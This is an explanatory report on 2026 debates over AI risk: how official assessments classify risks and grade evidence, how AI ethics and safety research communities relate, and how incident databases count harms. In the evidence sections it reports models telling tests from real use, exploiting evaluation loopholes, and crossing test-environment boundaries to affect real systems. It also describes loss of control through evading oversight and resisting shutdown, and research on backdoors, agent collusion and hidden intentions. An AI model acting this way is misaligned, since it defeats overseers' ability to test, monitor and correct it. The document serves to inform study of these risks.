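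The Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer's analysis from November 2026, judged that pro-safety campaign groups had done well and industry groups poorly, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A committee can back winners without causing their victory, so the groups' success is weak evidence of their influence. The subjects that candidates chose are better evidence of what voters cared about. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, published the same month by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, which are all near-term concerns.

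### Criticism of the groups' money and membership

The most persistent criticism of the extinction-focused groups is about their donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype, are among the movement's most influential funders, and both invested early in Anthropic. Opponents conclude that the movement promotes rules that would benefit Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, replied that campaigners are not raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he also saw a "real risk" that many in the movement are too close to the companies to propose anything that would hurt them. Anthropic has answered that effective governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

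Calls for a halt, such as ControlAI's, would hurt Anthropic along with other AI developers, and Public Citizen and its allies are suing the company. The suspicion is more reasonable when a group supports rules that Anthropic could easily meet and smaller competitors could not. That varies by rule and can't be determined from a list of donors.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Hickok criticizes the effect of the money, not the motives behind it. In Hickok's view, so much funding has gone to opposing camps that policymakers treat AI safety as something to embrace or reject, at a time when the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention. The Humanity AI pledge may shift that balance. It also means that groups on both sides of the old division depend on large private fortunes, sometimes the same one. Omidyar Network takes part in Humanity AI and, like the Future of Life Institute,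 is a member of the Pro-Human AI Coalition's steering committee.

After someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the incendiary language of "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The posts connect the suspect with the movement's ideas, but they do not show that the book or any campaign caused the attack.

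The other complaint is that the people who warn about humanity's future are not representative of humanity. Oganah, who was born in Kenya and has an audience that is about 70% women, said of the Berkeley gathering that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room". One Transformer reader said AI safety organisations make newcomers feel crazy if they do not accept "the doom thinking". Other readers recognised the experience, but anonymous comments cannot show how common it is. The AI ethics side has had a different makeup from the start. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* says that many of its leaders are women, people of colour or LGBTQ people, often with experience of the harms they describe, though it notes that nobody has taken a census.

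One reply from within the safety movement is that representation matters less for extinction risk than for other risks. The Transformer reader who had set the job market aside as a governance problem argued that extinction would affect everyone to the greatest possible degree, so it makes no sense to prioritize "the most impacted". That is a fair point about who would suffer, but it doesn't answer the critics' concern about who gets to decide, because a pause, a ban or a decision to carry on would each hurt some people far more than others.

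## How official reports sort the risks and grade the evidence

Governments and scientific bodies sort risks in their official assessments by what causes them or what they damage, rather than by when they might arise. This mostly keeps them out of the argument among advocacy groups about which risks should come first. The EU's AI Act ranks uses of AI by level of risk and places heavier duties on the riskier ones. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, separates risks in the technology itself from risks in its application and from their knock-on effects. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, includes both examples and has its own classification.

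### Three classifications

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts risks by cause. *Malicious use* is intentional harm through fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons. *Malfunctions* are unintended failures. *Systemic risks* arise from the widespread use of AI, even if every system works as designed. The report includes risks to jobs and human autonomy in this last category.

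The malfunctions category includes both near-term and long-term risks, from a chatbot that invents a medical fact to a system that escapes all human control. Grouping them makes sense if similar weaknesses cause both, such as developers' poor understanding of how their models work internally. But the first failure happens every day and the second has never happened, and readers can't tell this from the category's name.

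The World Internet Conference sorts risks by impact, in five areas:

- *Misuse and crime*: fraud, cyberattacks and access to dangerous knowledge.
- *Information integrity*: false or misleading content that damages public debate and trust.
- *Critical systems*: failures of AI in infrastructure, public services and important decisions.
- *Social cognition and structure*: slow effects on jobs, education, equality of opportunity and independent judgement.
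- *Catastrophic and existential risks*: loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

The conference accepts that one incident often belongs to several of these areas. This is partly because some areas are named for a cause, such as misuse, and others for an effect, such as damage to critical systems. If a criminal uses AI-written code to shut down a hospital's computers, the attack belongs to both.

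In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compiled 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and classified most of them in two ways. A *domain* taxonomy sorts them by the kind of hazard or harm, with seven domains and 24 subdomains that run from discrimination and privacy to misuse and failures of AI systems. A *causal* taxonomy sorts them by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after developers deploy the system. The team calls this last item "timing", but it doesn't separate near-term from long-term risks. A biased loan decision tomorrow and a takeover by a deployed system in 2060 would both count as "post-deployment".

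The MIT AI Risk Repository has grown quickly. Its first version, in August 2024, held about 770 categories of risk from 43 frameworks, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). The growth reflects how much people write about AI risk, not how many dangers there are, because the database adds an entry for a risk such as privacy each time another framework lists it. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Separating such meanings is one of the main uses of the catalogue.

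Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues could code by cause, 62% occur after deployment and 13% before it. On average, a framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and only 7% of frameworks mention risks from several AI systems interacting. These figures measure how much attention the frameworks give to risks. Slattery and colleagues state that they could not capture likelihood or severity, and they have not yet tested whether outside users would sort the same risk the same way.

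### One cloned voice under all three

Since April 2025, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has recorded campaigns in which attackers use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior government officials. The attackers try to win a target's trust and then get hold of accounts, sensitive information or money. The World Internet Conference cites these campaigns as an example of misuse and crime, and they would clearly fit in the other two classifications too.

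| Classification | Where the case goes | What stands out | What drops out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use: AI-generated content and criminal activity | The attacker's intention and the safeguards that might block it | Wider harm, as people stop trusting genuine calls |
| World Internet Conference | Misuse and crime | The victims' losses and the threat to public order | Who built the voice-cloning tool, and with what safeguards |
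| Slattery and colleagues | Domain: fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Cause: human, intentional, after deployment | A person's responsibility for the harm | The developer's choices before release; how likely or serious the fraud is |

The case is easy to classify because the caller wants money or access. If the caller uses the same voice to influence an election, each scheme moves the call to another category: manipulation in the Safety Report, information integrity in the World Internet Conference's list, and large-scale disinformation in the MIT database. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes a real case in which automated calls used the cloned voice of a sitting head of state to urge people not to vote in a primary election. The panel treats the calls as voter suppression and connects them with the right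 to take part in public affairs, which none of the three classifications would emphasize.

The choice of category affects which cases officials find. An official who looks up only fraud will miss the election calls, and an electoral commission may miss the FBI's cases, although the same safeguards on voice-cloning software might have stopped both. Coding by cause also tends to put all the responsibility on one party. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from human decisions and AI behaviour together, and they could not attribute 21% of the risks they coded to either a human or an AI system alone.

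### What the 2026 Safety Report leaves out

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition dropped all four and covered only "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that "arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". Several emerging risks, such as fraud and cyberattacks, already cause documented harm, so the category is not the same as long-term risks.

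Bengio and colleagues explain that uncertainty is greatest at the frontier, so a careful review of the evidence is most useful there. They also expected other assessments, especially the UN panel's, to cover broader concerns. They cite the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which gave rise to the series. The declaration emphasised frontier risks such as misuse and loss of control but also recognised human rights, fairness and privacy, so it could justify either a narrow or a broad scope.

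Dividing the work between two bodies is reasonable, but the boundary is hard to defend case by case. The report discusses in detail how people use "nudify" apps to make sexual images of women and girls without their consent, which hardly requires the most advanced AI, yet it leaves out discriminatory decisions. Bias also changes as systems advance. An AI agent that screens job applicants with little supervision raises questions that older scoring software did not. A minister who reads only this report, which Bengio's foreword calls the most rigorous assessment available, could easily conclude from the omission that bias matters less, though the report makes no such finding.

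The British government's role in the report gives some people another reason for suspicion. The government commissioned the report, and the secretariat sits within the UK AI Security Institute, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development. When the government changed the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Safety Report covered bias in its 2025 edition, published the month before the name change, but left it out of the next edition.

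The sequence is only weak evidence. The writers had full discretion over the report's content, and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations helped shape its scope. The report kept jobs and human autonomy, which it would probably have dropped too if it had simply followed the institute's new remit, since neither is a security matter.

### The UN panel's wider scope

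The UN panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, five months after the Safety Report. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity (United Nations, 2026), and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. He also leads the Safety Report, which makes the planned division of labour between the two assessments easier to believe.

The panel deals with bias, privacy, environmental damage, child safety and human rights alongside loss of control. It lists bias with deception, loss of control and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users whatever the facts) as "alignment risks", because in each case AI behaviour diverges from human goals and values. By that definition, the main concerns of the AI ethics and AI safety communities are instances of the same problem, though they may not have the same remedy. Developers can often find bias by comparing a system's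 results for different groups, but nobody can reliably detect when a model is hiding its intentions.

The panel's wider scope only partly makes up for what the Safety Report dropped. The panel covers privacy and discrimination fairly briefly and mentions copyright only in passing. It is most concrete about unequal performance between languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a sentence about "insecticides", an error that could endanger a patient's life.

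The UN General Assembly limited the panel's work to non-military AI, and the World Internet Conference chose the same limit for its report. As a result, neither the panel nor the report assesses autonomous weapons, though the MIT database has a category that covers them.

The panel's report uses "short-term" and "long-term" to describe stages of the technology, but it does not date these stages or sort the risks by them. The short-term stage includes larger models and early agents, and the long-term stage includes agents that organise and improve themselves.

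### How strong the official bodies judge the evidence to be

Bengio and colleagues call the evidence base "uneven". They consider the empirical evidence robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For others, especially risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

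There is strong evidence that criminals harm people with cloned voices and fake images, but nobody has systematic figures on how often this happens or how much harm results, partly because embarrassed victims keep quiet. On manipulation, Bengio and colleagues found many laboratory studies in which AI changed people's beliefs, but no sign yet of widespread real-world use.

In February 2026, the report concluded that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. That conclusion depends on a strict definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". According to a summary of the report on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, systems would need to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown to reach that point. By the same account, experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and current systems show early signs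 of such behaviour but are not yet very good at it.

That was a fair reading of evidence published before December 2025, but it depended on tests that had become less reliable. The Safety Report found that models had more often begun to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so the tests might have missed a dangerous ability. The verdict has also aged. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, and the Safety Report had already described autonomous operation as improving. By November, the World Internet Conference had cited cases in which frontier models crossed the boundaries of a test environment and affected real systems. Those cases fall short of the strict definition because people were able to step in, but they are a good reason to reassess the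 question rather than repeat the February answer.

The World Internet Conference published the most explicit grades, in a table that rates the evidence and the severity for each of its five areas. In condensed form:

| Area | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents and fast growth; strong for cyberattacks and fraud | Substantial harm already |
| Information integrity | False and synthetic content still spreading; detection unreliable | Substantial harm that reaches more and more people |
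| Critical systems | More high-risk uses; growing danger of failure and overreliance | Increasing harm, with potentially significant impact |
| Social cognition and structure | Changes in jobs, education and thinking still emerging | Limited so far, but cumulative |
| Catastrophic and existential | Little real-world exposure; mainly capability tests and expert judgement | Some harm emerging; potentially severe |

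The writing group compiled the table from model evaluations, incident records, and the judgements of experts and institutions. The table gives no scale for the grades and no rule for combining the three sources, and its entries mix different kinds of information. Under critical systems, the "evidence" is that organisations use AI in more high-risk settings, which shows exposure to danger, not actual harm. For misuse, growth in incidents counts towards both evidence and severity, although the World Internet Conference warns in a note that more media reports need not mean more incidents. Bias has no row of its own, so readers can't use the table to compare it with extinction.

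Some of the notes include caveats that the table leaves out. To illustrate the slow social effects, the report cites Bank of Korea research showing that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 268,000 in industries highly exposed to AI between June 2022 and June 2026. The report adds in a note that the research cannot isolate how much of the fall was due to AI.

The United Nations panel does not grade each risk. It lists examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, environmental impact and the use of AI by non-state groups to make biological or chemical weapons. Most of these concern things that are already happening, so the evidence can be weak for near-term risks as well as long-term ones. For example, there is no standard way to measure and report an AI system's environmental impact from manufacture to disposal. The panel also warns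 that most evidence comes from rich, English-speaking countries. Findings from one country may not hold in another. Research cited by the panel found a relative fall in employment of about 15% among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

### Who wrote the grades

The Safety Report and the World Internet Conference broadly agree on the order of the risks. Both put fraud and cyberattacks among the best documented, and both find that evidence for catastrophe comes mainly from tests and expert argument. The documents are better understood as products of one overlapping group of experts than as separate confirmations. The World Internet Conference cites the Safety Report for some of its own claims about cyberattacks. One of the conference's three leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also reviewed the Safety Report informally. Another,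 Zeng Yi, works at a Beijing institute whose tests supply some of the conference's evidence. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim version of the first Safety Report, lists Zeng as a member of the advisory panel. The overlap extends to the paper on the MIT database, which Stephen Casper helped write along with the Safety Report.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers of the Safety Report, and people from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei were among the experts and contributors to the conference's report. Their involvement does not show that the companies changed any grade, and companies know things about their own systems that outsiders do not. Among the Safety Report's senior advisers, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell warn of human extinction, whereas the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan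 is sceptical of such warnings. This disagreement makes a one-sided verdict less likely, although the advisers did not have to endorse the text.

### The evidence dilemma

AI changes faster than evidence about its effects arrives, so governments cannot simply wait for uneven evidence to improve. Bengio and colleagues call this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer damage that earlier action would have prevented.

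Warning labels on AI-generated video show how an early rule could disappoint. In one study the Safety Report cites, labels raised the share of these videos that people recognised as AI-generated from 10.7% to 21.6%. A law that only required labels would leave most viewers fooled, and might persuade politicians that they had dealt with the problem.

The United Nations panel puts more weight on the danger that evidence may arrive too late to use. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further, saying, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That is a political conclusion, not a finding of the panel, whose mandate forbids it to prescribe policy.

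How painful the dilemma is depends on the risk. Evidence about fraud or biased decisions builds up case by case, so a government can try a rule, measure the result and correct it. With loss of control, the evidence that would settle the argument might be the catastrophe itself. The World Internet Conference therefore recommends different responses according to how urgent a situation is and how bad the consequences could be:

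- Frequent but contained harms call for a rapid response.
- Slow, widespread effects call for long-term monitoring.
- Urgent situations with potentially irreversible consequences call for tests before deployment, with a way to shut the system down afterwards.
- Everything else can go through routine management.

This advice is sensible, but it doesn't remove the dilemma, because someone still has to decide how urgent and how irreversible a danger is before the evidence is available. The conference sets no thresholds for urgency or irreversibility.

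Some of the missing evidence already exists inside companies. The United Nations panel notes that developers largely design their own safety evaluations, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Rules that require disclosure, independent testing and incident reports are therefore among the easier early steps to justify, because they would be useful whether the danger is large or small, and a government could reverse them more easily than it could undo a catastrophe. These rules could still become a formality. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that they rarely include a way to measure whether they work in practice. Better reporting also wouldn't satisfy people who believe that the first serious loss of control could leave no chance to recover.

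## What published papers show about the two research communities

Published papers record what AI ethics and AI safety researchers study and whom they work with, so they can partly show whether the two are separate fields. Their subjects overlap a good deal, but their authors are much more separate. The best-known figure for that separation needs careful reading.

### What each field studies

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,555 papers collected by July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are all those published since 2018 at the field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so for the 1,780 safety papers they started with an existing collection and added work, including preprints, from individual researchers and organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety.

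The comparison includes ethics papers based on where they were published, and safety papers based on their subject or author. It leaves out ethics research in law and philosophy journals, but includes robotics papers by people who may never have thought of themselves as part of the AI safety community.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ran the titles and abstracts through topic modelling, in which software groups texts with similar meanings. They used the results to help draw up lists of 60 risks for the ethics papers and 56 for the safety papers. One of them then assigned up to three risks to each paper by hand, once from its own field's list and once from the two lists combined. The combined list shows overlap between the fields, because an ethics paper may fit a risk from the safety list.

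- *Mostly in ethics papers*: racial disparity, facial recognition, software that manages workers, the unequal effects of climate damage, and automated decisions that people have no way to challenge.
- *Mostly in safety papers*: systems that improve themselves, hidden "backdoors" that make a model misbehave on cue, collusion between AI agents, and written reasoning that does not reflect how a model reached its answer.
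- *In both*: systems that nobody can explain, badly specified systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, data of unknown origin, failures when conditions change, and misuse.

Ethics and safety researchers can ask different questions about the same topic. For systems that nobody can explain, ethics researchers ask whether a rejected loan applicant gets an explanation he or she can act on, while safety researchers ask whether developers can understand a model well enough to monitor and control it.

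The detailed counts don't match either field's reputation very well. Bias in automated decisions dominates the ethics list with 843 assignments, while job losses and wage polarisation received 15 and the energy use of AI received 14. The most common entry on the safety list is poor modelling choices, with 282, while self-improving systems received 37 and resistance to shutdown received 34. Much of the work classified as AI safety in this collection is ordinary engineering, partly because papers were selected so broadly. No second reader repeated the hand coding to check it, and the counts miss any risk that a paper discusses only in its main text.

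### Signs of convergence

The two sets of papers also seem to be growing more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to convert each paper's title and abstract into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared papers from the two fields using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. The average similarity rose over the years, but only safety papers moved towards the other field's typical paper.

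Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh present this only as a possible convergence and report it in a supplement. They warn that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform, which would raise the similarity even if researchers' views had not changed. That would not obviously explain why the movement is one-sided, unless safety researchers adopted the tools sooner. A change in subject matter could also explain the convergence. Many of the safety papers are about robots and agents that learn by trial and error, and if newer ones are more often about chatbots, they will read more like ethics papers regardless of the researchers' priorities.

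### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship and found that 83.1% of collaboration stays within one of the two communities. The blogger bradleclerc cites this figure in *Closing the Gap* to argue that the communities "don't really talk to each other".

The researchers searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard papers mainly about other subjects, which left 6,442. Papers that matched only safety terms were labeled "safety", those that matched only ethics terms "ethics", and the rest "mixed". Authors were labeled in the same way, based on all their papers. The final network has 4,564 authors with at least two papers each, and links any two who have written together.

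The 83.1% is the share of links that join people from the same field, a property known as homophily. If two groups of similar size paired up at random, about half the links would fall within a group, so the preference for one's own field is strong. But the figure does not measure disagreement or ignorance of the other side's work. People tend to write with their colleagues and students, and Roytburg and Miller deliberately left out citations, so a safety researcher could read ethics papers every week without affecting the result.

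The 83.1% figure also seems to depend on how the study treated authors classed as mixed between the two fields, who make up about 51% of the repeat authors in the network. The separate rates for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%) combine to give exactly 83.1% if every link joins two people from those two groups alone. Roytburg and Miller therefore appear to have either excluded the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. The large mixed share is weak evidence of integration, because a single term such as "transparency", which is on the ethics list, can make a safety paper and its authors mixed.

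Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of authors a chain of five co-authorships can connect. The share was 16.9% for pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random, which shows that the fields are separated. But it was 23.6% for two safety researchers and only 15.0% for two ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were harder to connect with each other than with safety researchers. Some of the distance between the fields therefore comes from how scattered ethics researchers are.

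bradleclerc also writes that connectivity drops to zero without the top 1% of bridging authors, which misreads the study. The 1% of authors with the most links lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected people, the share of routes through the top 1% fell to zero, but the top 5% still carried 81.8%, so routes remained. Nor is the reliance on a few people peculiar to this divide. With shuffled labels, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the routes.

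### Why topics can converge while people stay apart

Two teams can test the same chatbot, one for racial stereotypes and the other for instructions on making weapons. Software that compares meanings will rate their abstracts as similar, yet the teams may have different supervisors, conferences and funders, and never meet. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. They also pooled six years of papers, so their figure cannot show whether collaboration is rising. It may be rising as the papers become more similar, but at a different rate.

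The main barrier, according to bradleclerc's post, is money. In its hypothetical example, a researcher wants to study racial bias with interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, but safety funders find the proposal too concerned with justice and ethics funders find it too technical. This is plausible, but the post includes no real application that failed for either reason. Its claim that a researcher who does both "basically doesn't exist" is overstated, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite papers from ethics conferences that study bias in what a model has learned using autoencoders, a tool safety researchers use to find concepts inside models.

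Researchers also differ in their training and the methods they prefer. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which examines views on research with human subjects, such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork. Respondents from every discipline wanted more evidence of how AI affects people, but they disagreed over which methods produce valid evidence. Technical researchers tended to value research with human subjects less, and collaborated less across disciplines. Some of them still criticized their own side's habits, and one interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric".

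Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so their respondents were probably more open to the other side than most. The divide they found was also between technical researchers and other respondents, which is different from the divide between safety and ethics. Someone who designs mathematical measures of fairness, for example, is a technical researcher in AI ethics.

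### Four ways of dealing with the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways researchers deal with the tension between the fields. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the 3,536 papers with an available full text and give each two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engages with the other field's positions and one for how far it integrates the two fields' concerns.

| Mode | What it involves | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Illustration |
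|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Attacking the other field's position or standing | 1.5% | 0.3% | Gebru and Torres's argument that a focus on future existential threats obscures present harm |
| Disengagement | Leaving the other field's arguments alone | 96.0% | 94.8% | A robotics paper on safe contact with objects that never mentions bias |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledging the other field while working separately | 1.4% | 2.7% | A conference with separate tracks for ethics and safety |
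| Critical bridging | Working on a shared problem while being open about disagreements | 1.2% | 2.1% | Training a model on human preferences while asking whose preferences should count |

Only 32 papers in the formal literature are openly hostile, 26 of them from ethics, and only 59 bridge the two fields, 38 of them from safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a low score shows only that a paper does not discuss the other field's positions. A robotics engineer, for example, has no reason to bring up hiring software. A figure of around 95% would be more informative alongside a comparable one for two neighbouring fields that get on well.

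The small categories are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all 172 papers that the model first put in them, but only 100 of the others. If 1% of the rest also belonged in the small categories, the model would have missed more than 30 papers, about as many as are in the whole confrontation group. Their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the improved figure is not an independent check.

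The two fields engage with each other over values. Moral reasoning features in about 30% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. Bridging authors use safety techniques to give a model certain values, while confrontational authors question whether people's conflicting values can be combined into one target. None of the bridging or confrontational papers deals with making systems robust against attack, but a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

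This causes practical problems because a remedy for one field's problem can make the other's worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models biased the models' predictions against marginalised groups. They want researchers to study such side effects systematically and to work out together what a safety evaluation can prove. Researchers in both fields would probably be willing to join the second project, since about three-quarters of the papers on each side, excluding the disengaged group, deal with whether the evidence behind safety claims is good enough.

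### Many views, or one real dispute?

Bristow and colleagues think it is a mistake to divide people into two camps. People also disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether concentrated corporate power is undemocratic and whether it is dangerous to publish powerful models for anyone to use. Their answers may correlate with the two camps, but many people hold combinations of views that fit neither. Security specialists, open-source developers, investors and people in poorer countries have concerns of their own. People on both the political left and right believe in uncontrollable AI.

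Bristow and colleagues rely on examples and on other people's sketches of the range of opinion rather than on a survey, so they show that mixed views exist but not how common they are. They also withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check several of the accusations they report. They believe that only a minority reject attempts to bridge the divide, but give no figures.

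They accept that the disagreement is real and describe the likelihood of AI agents that people cannot control as "arguably one of the root differences", because opinions on urgency, spending and regulation follow from it. Häggström bases the opposing case on the same question, which better manners and joint conferences cannot settle. He argues that resources should go elsewhere if the AI Now Institute's co-founder Meredith Whittaker is right that existential risk is "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", but that trying to silence the people who work on it is a serious error if she is wrong.

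Häggström expected the two sides to accuse each other equally, but concluded that calls for the other side to give up public attention come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The count of 26 confrontational papers from ethics and 6 from safety is consistent with this. However, Häggström writes openly from the safety side, and academic papers are only part of the record. Bristow and colleagues collected complaints about treatment that could easily go unrecorded in conference papers, including that safety researchers dismissed ethics concerns as "pet issues" and that companies penalised people who raised them.

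Even if the two communities agreed on every probability, they would still disagree on questions of value, such as whether future generations or the worst-off should come first. Bristow and colleagues suspect that differences in background and privilege explain part of this disagreement.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. In the complaints that Bristow and colleagues collected, ethics researchers object to probabilities of catastrophe given without evidence, while safety researchers object that their concerns are dismissed without a sound argument.

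According to bradleclerc, some ethics researchers, including Gebru, object that a company could pass a test for dangerous capabilities and use the result to defend itself while present harms continue. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (who also works at Google DeepMind) accept that bridging the two communities may dilute meaningful governance in some settings. They argue only for cooperation on shared research problems and leave out funding, lobbying and political philosophy, although they say money and politics may be the main causes of confrontation.

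## Recorded harms from AI in use

The most direct evidence about AI risk comes from systems that people already use. It includes news reports, lawsuits, complaints to the police and employment figures. But someone may have lost money or a job for reasons that had little to do with AI, and one proven case does not show how many others there are. It therefore helps to ask whether each kind of harm happened, whether AI caused it, and how common it is.

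### How the OECD monitor works

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a large public count called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A *hazard* is an event in which an AI system could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so.

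Software does nearly all the work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that report the same event.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
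3. The models then classify each article about an event separately, and the most common label wins.
4. Another model writes a title and a summary and labels the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether any of them describes the same event.

The OECD does not verify the news stories and warns that the monitor may contain errors and omissions.

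According to the World Internet Conference, the monitor held about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for January to August 2026. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 6,900 (4,600 × 12 ÷ 8), 50% more than in 2025. The increase from 2024 to 2025 was about 70%.

### Why more records do not mean equally more harm

Much of the increase could come from the growth of news about AI. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This shows that the raw count rises when journalists write more about AI, but not that harm fell, since AI news also covers product launches and share prices.

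The totals also include hazards, some of which are only warnings. Of 17 consecutive records dated 12 to 14 September 2026, eight were hazards. They included a speech by China's security minister, an appeal by the UN's human rights chief and a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI agents could soon take over the internet. Two more covered what appears to be a single news story, a call by the heads of leading AI companies for slower development. The total is therefore partly a count of warnings, which weakens it as proof that AI is getting more dangerous.

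An old harm can be recorded again as a new incident because the software adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD expects the software to misclassify later coverage as a separate event. One of the September incidents was Iowa's plan for spending $126 million from a settlement with Meta over harm that social media had allegedly done to teenagers long before.

The OECD also changed the monitor's method, switching to language models in November 2024, and is still reclassifying older records. The monitor's running total fell from about 17,629 in mid-September 2026 to about 17,048 roughly two days later, then reached about 18,100 in early October. A drop of nearly 600 in two days makes the total a poor basis for fine comparisons between years. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, uses the monitor more cautiously. It sorts the reports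 into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes, which is a measure of attention.

Some of the growth is probably real. If twice as many people use AI and each runs the same risk as before, harm doubles even though no system has become more dangerous. A survey of businesses in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, suggests a smaller increase than the news does. The share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

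### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project launched in 2020, accepts reports from anyone, and human editors decide whether AI was involved enough for a case to qualify. Stanford HAI counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The OECD monitor registered 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

Stanford HAI considers the smaller database's records better, but says its editors work more slowly and its coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases. The database's growth also depends on how much its editors get done. They added about 100 records from August to October 2025, 108 in the next three months and 148 from May to July 2026.

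*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains how a search can shape the results. Reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search backwards through the local press, and as a result at least 15 of the 148 new records concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The date a record was added can also mislead, since one of the arrests added in 2026 took place in 2021.

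A team at MIT uses language models to sort the database's reports by type of risk. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight models with two expert reviewers to test whether the models were as consistent as people.

Neither database counts victims. The AI Incident Database has one record for an alleged fraud with more than 20,000 victims and one for a delivery robot that crashed into a bus shelter. Both databases are good for finding out what kinds of harm occur, but police figures, court cases and official statistics are usually better for judging a particular risk.

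### Six kinds of harm

| Harm | Did it happen? | Did AI cause it? | How common is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and impersonation | Yes | It helped, but much of the fraud might have happened anyway | Partial counts only |
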